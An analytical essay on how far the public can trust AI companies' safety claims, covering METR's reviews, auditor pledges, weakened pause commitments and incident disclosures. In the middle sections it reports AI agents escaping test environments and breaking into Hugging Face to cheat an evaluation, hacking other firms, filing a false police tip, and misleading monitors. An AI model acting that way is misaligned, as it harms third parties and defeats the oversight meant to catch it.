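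Giving reviewers this kind of access takes staff time. In an earlier and more limited review, Anthropic gave the biosecurity group SecureBio 110 pages of extra material and answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months. Critical verdicts could harm a company much more than the lost staff time, and METR has a record of issuing them. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risks of automating AI research and wrote that the report did not "adequately support" its conclusion. METR had significant objections to the reasoning and thought that a staff survey Anthropic cited provided little evidence about the overall risk.

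METR's next critical review came out on 20 October, under older terms that let Anthropic block publication or cut any part. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic made no cuts and that they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's review. As Akinai recounts, METR agreed that Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of safeguards or training. METR also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably have detected a high risk. A company that only wanted praise would have had good reason to block the review.

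The public learned less from METR's next assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If AI does more and more of the work of building the next AI, risks could grow faster than people can respond. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could speed up other developers. For this assessment, it could remove anything that wasn't already public, which is broader than the preset categories in the October announcement. METR was allowed to say that there had been cuts, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

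Even so, METR's access changed what outsiders knew. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Its central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

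The public sentence was a defensible summary of the central estimate, but it left out how close the estimate was to two and how unsure Anthropic was. These omissions matter because Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for this risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

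Anthropic could still end the arrangement, since it gave METR access voluntarily. Ending it would be embarrassing after such a public announcement, and METR could tell people what access it had lost. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic also aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. If governments made the access compulsory, no developer could withdraw it after a bad review.

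### The auditors promised to the White House

According to Anthropic, the six companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, and reports that they have agreed to hire auditors by 31 December.

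All six companies signed the pledge, so we can learn almost nothing from their signatures about which is most careful. We could learn much more from the terms they agree with their auditors. Going by Anthropic's description, a company could satisfy the pledge whether or not its auditor needs the company's permission to publish. A careless company would find it much easier to accept an auditor who needs permission. It would also want to choose what the auditor looks at, and to keep the right to replace an auditor who finds too much.

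It is also unclear what the auditors will check. Financial auditors compare a company's accounts with an agreed set of rules. According to Reuters, minimum standards for the AI companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, worried in September that people were talking about "verifying" and "auditing" before the science could support it. Companies don't usually make standardised safety claims that an auditor could prove true or false, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. An auditor can check whether a company followed its own procedures, but that doesn't show that the procedures were good enough.

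### Reporting one's own failures

We usually believe people who admit to something embarrassing, because they had a reason to keep quiet. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both admitted that their models had broken into other companies' systems during tests. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) summarises these admissions. OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an internal evaluation. OpenAI said that its safeguards had been "intentionally not enabled" during the test, and its own report showed that its monitoring had failed to flag the agents' actions. Anthropic's Claude models hacked three companies while running without the safety monitoring that Anthropic uses on its public versions.

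These admissions are much more informative than a promise to take safety seriously. Critics could quote specific failures from them, and the AI companies can't take them back. The companies that the models broke into could also check the reports against their own records. METR has since published a brief independent investigation of the Hugging Face incident.

But some of the admissions were more voluntary than others. Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, and a day later Fortune reported that OpenAI said its models were responsible. Once a victim has gone public, even a careless company may decide that confessing is safer than waiting to be identified. A better test is whether a company reports an incident that nobody outside would have discovered. Anthropic's report that Claude had sent a false tip to a police website came closer to this, because the police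 had treated the tip as spam.

Disclosure theory explains why it matters whether outsiders can check a company's claims. Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, describes cheap talk as one extreme, where people can lie freely. At the other extreme, people can keep quiet but can't lie, because others can verify whatever they say. Silence then becomes suspicious. If customers know a company has test results and refuses to show them, they can assume the results are bad. They can't draw this conclusion about incidents they have never heard of, because they can't tell a company that is hiding something from one that has nothing to report.

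Judging companies by how many incidents they disclose can also penalize those that monitor their models most carefully. By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). A company that searches its records thoroughly will find more cases than a less thorough one, so a long list could mean worse models or better monitoring. If the public treats every disclosure as proof of carelessness, companies will disclose fewer incidents.

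The delays are harder to excuse. Most of those 19 cases dated from May or June. In June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, but the government did not hear about it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the false tip about unsolved murders to the Philadelphia police. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026).

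A company may report a problem late because it hesitated to tell the victim or because it hadn't noticed the problem, and outsiders often can't tell which. An admission made months late is still against the company's interest, but it's less useful to the people who could have acted on it, and the company has had time to decide how to present it. A fixed deadline for telling victims would be a stronger commitment because a missed deadline would be easy to prove.

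Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, drew a general lesson about AI companies from the incidents. "We can't trust them completely to tell us about the safety of models," Gioino quotes him as telling reporters. He also said that the AI tools investigators used to review the agents' records were "super, super unreliable". If so, even a company that wants to report everything may not know everything that happened.

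### Why a good safety score may say little

Companies also offer test results as evidence of care. System cards often report scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models. A high score on a safety benchmark looks convincing because the company must have worked to achieve it. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Ren and colleagues, showed that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with models' general capabilities, so a high score may reflect work on making the model more capable rather than safer.

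The researchers collected dozens of language models' scores on ordinary tests of ability in subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge. Models that do well on one of these tests tend to do well on the others. The researchers used principal component analysis, a statistical method for finding the weighted combination of scores that best captures the differences between models, to give each model a single number for its general capability. They then measured how closely that number tracked the models' scores on each safety benchmark.

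Scores on many of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with general capability, and also with the computing power used in training. These benchmarks included TruthfulQA, which asks questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions, and ETHICS, which tests whether a model can predict common moral judgments. Both partly test knowledge and reasoning, so a developer can raise its scores by building a more capable model without doing anything extra for safety. Scores on benchmarks for bias and for resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into breaking its rules, correlated much less with capability. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models were more dangerous.

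In terms of the worked example, a careless firm with a powerful model gets many of the good scores without working for them. Customers still benefit from a model that repeats fewer misconceptions, whatever the developer was aiming for, but they can't tell from the score whether the developer gave up anything for safety. Ren and colleagues wanted researchers to report how closely a new safety benchmark tracks capability, so that readers can distinguish progress in safety from progress in capability.

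More recently, critics have questioned whether the tests measure the right behaviour. According to Cotra, it's hard to tell whether training has made models safer or just taught them to game the benchmarks. METR found a similar weakness in the August risk report, where Anthropic had used a benchmark of concealment to judge whether its models could evade internal monitoring. Akinai explains that METR thought the benchmark was a poor measure of that ability because it missed tactics such as convincing the monitor that a harmful action was legitimate. Models later used this tactic in real incidents.

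Chan complained that companies may test a model under different conditions from those in which they use it. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, adds that evaluators use inconsistent methods, which makes results hard to compare. According to EconoTimes, she also says that testing a model alone can miss the effect of the software around it, which can make a weaker model outperform a stronger one. So a company that reports a good score should also explain what it tested, with which software and under which safeguards. An outside evaluator with enough access can then check the score by repeating the test.

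### Where the theory runs into trouble

The worked example depends on knowing that the review costs a careful firm 4 and a careless one 14. Nobody outside a real company has figures like these. We don't know what OpenAI lost by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, or how much Anthropic thinks leaks and bad publicity from METR's access might hurt it. CSET notes that companies may also think about costs differently from governments, or from firms in other countries and industries. Outsiders who overestimate a company's sacrifice will give the company too much credit.

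A signal can be profitable and still be believable. Letting METR in might win Anthropic contracts with banks and hospitals, and critics could then call the review marketing. But in the example, the careful firm accepts the review because it profits from it. The signal fails only if careless firms can profit from it too. Suppose being thought careful became worth 20 instead of 10. A careless firm could then pay 14 for a review and still come out 6 ahead, as long as people took its acceptance as proof of care. With companies worth trillions of dollars, the rewards may now be large enough to make expensive gestures worthwhile for almost any firm. The reviewers' findings would then matter much more than the company's decision to let them in.

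How much a review reveals about a firm depends heavily on how strict the reviewers are. If they are lenient, a careless firm has less to lose from a review, so more careless firms will accept one. If 60% of careless firms accepted instead of 10%, observers should put the chance that a reviewed firm is careful at about 36%, hardly higher than for a firm that has only published a policy.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Much of the evidence of closeness comes from METR, which has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. SE Gyges thinks the rules that financial auditors follow would probably force METR to step aside.

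METR seems fairly independent of Anthropic financially. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of the leading ones, although it uses significant amounts of free access to their models. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in funding commitments from the previous six months, according to METR's *Updates*, so it doesn't need Anthropic as a customer. By contrast, Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluation work, as Akinai reports. Anthropic says it would prefer the money to come from a pooled fund or from governments, but that neither source exists yet. METR's harsh reviews also suggest that its social ties haven't made it reluctant to criticise Anthropic, though we can't know what reviewers without those ties would have written.

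The dependence on access is harder to remove. METR can study an AI company from the inside only if the company lets it in, and its contacts there may be taking risks. One of three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October reported being told that the problem was how they had communicated with METR. Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. But bank examiners have a legal right to be there, so a bank that dislikes their findings can't make them leave.

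## Have the companies kept their public promises?

The leading AI companies have kept many of their promises to test their models and report the results. They have a worse record on promises to hold back a model whose dangers they can't control. Since 2025, several have loosened or dropped these pledges, usually arguing that one company's pause does little good while its rivals go ahead.

### Eight promises to the White House

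The most systematic check so far covers the pledges that companies began making to the White House in July 2023. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that signed. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI went first. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. They made eight commitments:

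- to have insiders and outsiders attack their models in search of dangers, known as red-teaming
- to share information about risks with governments and each other
- to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy
- to reward outsiders who find and report flaws
- to help people recognise AI-generated sound and images
- to publish what their models can do, where they fail and what they are suitable for
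- to research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
- to support AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, such as climate change and cancer

The researchers turned these into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the wording of the pledges. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, as of the end of 2024, showed that the answer was yes. News reports and leaks didn't count. Two researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The team blamed much of the disagreement on vague commitments.

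The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 points out of 30, ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed two months later averaged 45%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. They averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders for reporting flaws, and eight scored zero. That surprised the researchers, because a reward attracts more reports if people know about it. The highest average, 92%, was for helping people recognise AI-generated media, but half the companies received full marks automatically because they made no models that produce sound or images. The other half averaged 84%.

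### Why a low score may mean silence

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company that protects its model weights well has good reason to keep its methods secret. Still, at least one company scored a point on each of the three questions about weights, so some disclosure must be possible. Anthropic, for instance, was the only one to mention a programme for detecting threats from its own staff.

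Some of the promises may also never have applied to the companies that failed to keep them. The July 2023 pledge covered only models more powerful than any available at the time, and some later signatories mostly don't develop models. Wang and colleagues concluded that governments should write different commitments for different kinds of company.

Other scores are probably too generous, because the researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company was also doing something that worked against it. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. A point also doesn't show that the promise changed what a company did. All 16 companies passed the question on reporting their models' capabilities, which they would want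 to advertise anyway.

The scores are therefore best read as a measure of how much each company lets the public check. The researchers suggested that companies publish a report six months after making a pledge, listing what they did about each part of it. The outside auditors that companies promised in the 2026 accord could go further than such reports.

### What the AI Safety Index found

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers more recent conduct and uses expert judgement instead of yes-or-no questions. Seven reviewers graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence collected up to 3 June. The evidence came from public documents, test results and a survey, which Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer. Each reviewer decided how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

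Anthropic came first in the 2026 AI Safety Index with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above a C- for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping very powerful AI under control. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), the grades do not certify how safely any particular model performs, because they also cover matters such as governance and transparency.

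The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger limit. They thought this had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. They also noted that the same four companies had gradually reversed their bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026.

The institute isn't neutral, since it campaigns for strong action on AI risk. In 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a six-month halt to training the most powerful models. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that several of the reviewers share its concerns, including Sneha Revanur, who runs a group that lobbies for AI regulation. The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether one harsh reviewer lowered a company's grade.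 Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that publish their model weights, which lets customers add whatever controls they need.

A different panel might well have given higher grades, but anyone can compare the old and new text of a pledge to see whether the company weakened it.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

The best-known promise of this kind is Anthropic's 2023 pledge to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) made the promise more specific. It covered the case where Anthropic had a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons, but couldn't yet protect that model properly from theft. If a new model in training was as capable, Anthropic promised, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard", its name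 for the required protection.

A footnote qualified this promise. If a rival built equally dangerous models without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own models would then add little to the total risk. Anthropic would also have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for GovAI, Williams and Freund note that the 2023 version had allowed such loosening only in an "extreme emergency". They conclude that the promise was always conditional, but that Anthropic let people believe it was binding.

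In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed the promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, separates what the company will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It "cannot commit to following" the second list alone. It now promises to delay development in only two situations, both involving a model that could replace or dramatically speed up large teams of top researchers:

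- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, in which case it will delay for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has its catastrophic risks under control, in which case it will delay until its own precautions are as good.

That leaves out a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic wrote that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, but it doesn't promise to. A promise to pause would hurt Anthropic most in such a race, and would also be most useful to the public then.

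Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite. It argued that if careful developers paused and others didn't, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do useful safety research. It also said that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped in 2023, and that the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. On the last point, it cited a report in which the research organisation RAND called the highest level of security "currently not possible".

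Anthropic had also found its danger thresholds much harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but its results were still ambiguous. Such studies took so long that stronger models were available by the time they ended.

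The company kept its existing safeguards and added new duties. It must publish, every three to six months, a report on the overall risk from its models. The August 2026 report that METR criticised was one of these. It must also publish safety goals, which it says are not "hard commitments", and grade its own progress towards them.

Many outsiders who followed the policy closely thought that Anthropic had broken its word, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first. They feared that it made the release of an unacceptably dangerous model more likely, and that companies that had copied Anthropic's policy would copy the retreat without the new reports. They later became more favourable because they preferred an honest retreat to a promise that nobody expected Anthropic to keep. In their view, the alternatives were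 worse. Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, or left it in place and used the footnote to avoid it, which would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind add their own conditions

OpenAI calls its safety framework the Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk", but would now consider releasing "high risk" models if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger. The change is smaller than it sounds because the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards. OpenAI could already have released a model with dangerous abilities if its safeguards had brought the risk down to medium. Under the 2025 version, the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk,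 and OpenAI decides what is sufficient.

The clause on rivals is a bigger change. It lets OpenAI lower its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable protections. Fortune noted that this could apply even to a model with "critical" risk, the highest category. OpenAI reasons, much as Anthropic does in its footnote, that its own safeguards can do less to protect the world once a rival's unprotected model is available.

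OpenAI attached conditions to the clause in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, and would publicly admit any adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions make the clause harder to abuse, and outsiders could check the public admission.

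*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted on an AI safety forum, welcomed the framework's clearer structure and its new attention to models that misbehave while OpenAI is using them internally. But the author didn't consider the framework "much of a commitment" because it said so little about how confident OpenAI must be in its safeguards.

In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising the framework again, after its Astra model had come close to the "critical" threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model had met the threshold. With the right tools, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said this called for stronger safeguards, and it released GPT-6 Astra later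 that month.

Google DeepMind made its change earlier and with less publicity. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, it said that if a model reached a warning level before the right safeguards were ready, it would put development or deployment on hold, or take other steps such as more precise testing. In the February 2025 version, it described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It argued that the safeguards would protect society only if all the relevant developers used them.

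Google DeepMind has also extended its framework to cover manipulation, models that pursue the wrong goals, and models it uses only internally. The Future of Life Institute praised those additions but urged the company to reverse its "backsliding" on pauses. The institute added that outsiders can't tell who inside Google DeepMind could halt a release without its executives' agreement.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

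Critics often cite a promise OpenAI made in July 2023, when it announced a team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over the next four years. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, and the researcher Jan Leike led the team.

Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune then reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received close to a fifth of the computing power and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests.

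OpenAI said it was spreading the team's work across its research groups. Altman agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do. In August 2024, Altman described the pledge as a commitment to give at least 20% of computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company.

That differs from the original promise. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023 and has 1,000 now. The original, read narrowly, required 20 units for research on controlling very powerful AI. Altman's version requires 200, but any work that OpenAI classes as safety can count. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring of its models adds about 20% in computing overhead. Monitoring might count towards Altman's version, but it isn't the research that OpenAI promised in 2023.

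If Fortune's sources were right, OpenAI failed the team the promise was about. It would be harder to prove that the company has broken the pledge itself, because the four years don't end until July 2027, the announcement said other teams would contribute, and outsiders can't check either version without OpenAI's internal accounts. A pledge with a yearly figure and a definition of what counted toward it would have been much easier to enforce.

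### The dismissals of October 2026

The other case concerns how OpenAI treats the employees who help it keep its promises. On 1 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. A week later the three published a letter denying that they had mishandled anything. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), they addressed it to OpenAI's safety committees and its Mission Advisory Council.

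Kelvin Chan of the Associated Press, in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), gives both accounts of the firings. Korbak reported being told that the reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak replied that "talking to METR" was part of the job. The letter said Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes the three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term corporate interests. They also worried that their former colleagues would now be afraid to disagree openly.

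OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and gave no further details.

Outsiders can't yet tell which account is right. A company that gives evaluators access needs rules about what its staff may tell them, and a safety researcher can break those rules. But a company could also use such rules to punish staff whose candour had become inconvenient. To decide, an investigator would need to see the policy, the messages, and how OpenAI had treated other employees who had shared similar material.

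The letter urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors work inside the company. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other organisations were starting this work. That is good evidence that OpenAI didn't abandon the promise after the dispute, but the assessors will learn less if the dismissals have made employees reluctant to talk to them.

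### Did the promises give way, or did the companies learn?

One reading of this record is that companies keep voluntary promises only until doing so hurts their business. The other is that they wrote their policies before they knew the facts and should revise them as they learn more. In 2023, Anthropic's models were essentially chatbots. By 2026 they could use computers and carry out long tasks alone, so it would be strange if the original rules had needed no changes.

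The two readings overlap, because the companies name competition as one of the things they have learned about. Firstpost reports that Anthropic explained its rewrite to Business Insider by citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. But some of Anthropic's reasons were newer than others. In 2023 it could hardly have known how ambiguous its tests for biological weapons would prove, but it knew that it had rivals, and OpenAI's Charter had warned in 2018 of a race without time for precautions. Anthropic could therefore have put the condition about rivals at the front of its first policy.

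The direction of the changes can help distinguish between the readings. A company that was simply learning would sometimes find that it had been too lax and tighten its rules. Companies have done this with reporting and monitoring. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an outside review of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all internal uses in which models have tools. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all changed their promises to pause in ways that gave themselves more freedom.

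A rule change also deserves more suspicion when it comes just before the rule would apply than when it comes years earlier. Anthropic's old policy had a threshold for models that could do all the work of a junior researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to make a written case that it had reduced the risk from models with harmful goals to an acceptable level. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its newest model hadn't crossed the threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it replaced the threshold with a higher one and dropped the obligation.

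Anthropic had published a report on the risk of sabotage by that model anyway, which covered some of the work the old rule would have required. It also said openly that it was restructuring the policy before reaching the higher levels, which is better than quietly missing a requirement. Still, the timing is what one would expect if the rule had started to constrain the company.

Smaller episodes fit both readings. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late. It then lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six, saying, plausibly, that rushing had made the tests worse. In May 2025, the month it first switched on its stricter safeguards, it narrowed the range of insider thefts they had to prevent. It argued that the few employees capable of such a theft made little difference to the risks in question.

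We should also look at what companies do when caution puts them at a disadvantage and no rule requires it. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after the Hugging Face break-in. If the pause was long enough to matter, it is evidence that competition doesn't always override caution. But OpenAI has drawn much the same lesson from it as Anthropic, that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a post in which the company said the pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage and proposed common limits for this reason.

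Judging by the public evidence, companies seem to have weakened their promises to pause more because of competition than because of what they learned, though learning explains many of their changes to testing and reporting. This doesn't prove bad faith, since a sincere company could decide, perhaps correctly, that pausing while its competitors continued would do no good.

If a company is sincere, though, it should want rules that bind its rivals as well. Williams and Freund make this point about Anthropic, whose efforts to win stronger regulation seemed to them weaker than its own argument called for. The companies' lobbying on particular bills is therefore good evidence of whether they are sincere. A law or agreement that made every leading developer prove its safeguards before going further would provide better evidence. It would remove the main reason Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind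 have for not promising to pause, and anyone could then see whether they restored the promise.

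## Is warning about danger a way of selling AI?

The companies that loosened their promises to pause still warn that AI could be catastrophic. The warnings probably help them with some investors and large customers, but there is little evidence that this is why the companies give them. Critics tend to treat three charges as one: that the warnings advertise how powerful the product is, that they distract people from harm AI is already doing, and that they encourage rules that favour large firms. Each charge needs its own evidence, because a warning could have any one of these effects without the others.

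### Who makes the charges

Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, makes a mild version of the advertising charge in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. Serazio argues that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could kill everyone: "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails." Serazio accepts that the danger may be real and thinks the warnings help sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to. *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), published in the socialist magazine Jacobin, is harsher. It treats extinction as a fantasy and warnings about it as a way for insiders to say that their work "demands unprecedented investment".

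Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, says the warnings are a distraction. In an Associated Press analysis published by ABC News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), Shoker said that the industry is more comfortable talking about unproven threats than about data centres, surveillance or war. Shoker pointed out that armed forces already use AI systems to kill people. In 2024, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, and two colleagues similarly argued that attention to hypothetical chemical, biological and nuclear weapons had crowded out discussion of the AI that armed forces already use for surveillance and targeting.

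David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on technology, is the best-known source of the charge of regulatory capture. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, makes a version of the charge that doesn't assume a deliberate strategy. It argues that fear of superintelligence leads to decisions that make AI less transparent and concentrate it in fewer hands.

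These critics come from opposed political camps. Sacks wants less regulation of AI, while Shoker wants more attention to its military uses. They agree that the warnings serve the companies but disagree about how, so their agreement is less impressive than it sounds. Some of them also have interests of their own. Johnston (2026) argues in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders and political groups have been promoting the story that AI safety is a "psyop", and have their own reasons for wanting AI left unregulated. Johnston grants that well-funded groups are also spreading warnings about AI, and that people should be sceptical of those too.

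### GPT-2, the model that wasn't so dangerous

OpenAI first faced widespread accusations of using warnings as advertising in February 2019, when it announced its text generator GPT-2. It published only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam and abuse. Newspapers reported that OpenAI had built something too dangerous to release. Some researchers accused it of seeking such headlines, and complained that they couldn't check its claims without the full model.

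OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November 2019. It said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse by then. Two computer science graduates had already published their own copy of the full model in August, so the delay kept a model of that kind from the public for a few months at most.

The worry about GPT-2 itself turned out to be wrong, as Altman now says, but it fit later models better, since they write fluent spam and fake news far more easily. OpenAI also had no product to sell in February 2019, although it set up a profit-making arm the next month and attracted a billion dollars from Microsoft that summer, which the publicity may have helped it do. But the episode has also hurt the industry, because sceptics have cited GPT-2 ever since when a company says that a model is too dangerous to release.

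### Claude Mythos Preview, the model that could do what Anthropic said

The next famous case, Claude Mythos Preview, came seven years later. People first heard of the model through a draft blog post, which leaked because of human error and a badly configured website, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. The draft warned of models that could exploit software flaws much faster than defenders could respond.

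Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026. In Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers hadn't known about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It described three that developers had since fixed:

- a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it
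- a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without noticing the problem
- several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most servers, which the model combined to take complete control of a machine

Anthropic said it didn't plan to release the model to the public. It gave access to partners including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had similar tools. It offered them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic also published a 244-page document on the model, the first time it had done so for a model it wasn't selling.

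Participants could still buy access once the free use ran out, at $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that they sent to the model and $125 per million that it wrote. The partners were also large businesses that any AI company would want as customers. A cynic could describe the project as an exclusive free trial that brought excellent publicity. A supporter could reply that the makers of operating systems and browsers should be the first to have a flaw-finding tool, and that Anthropic gave up whatever it could have earned from everyone else.

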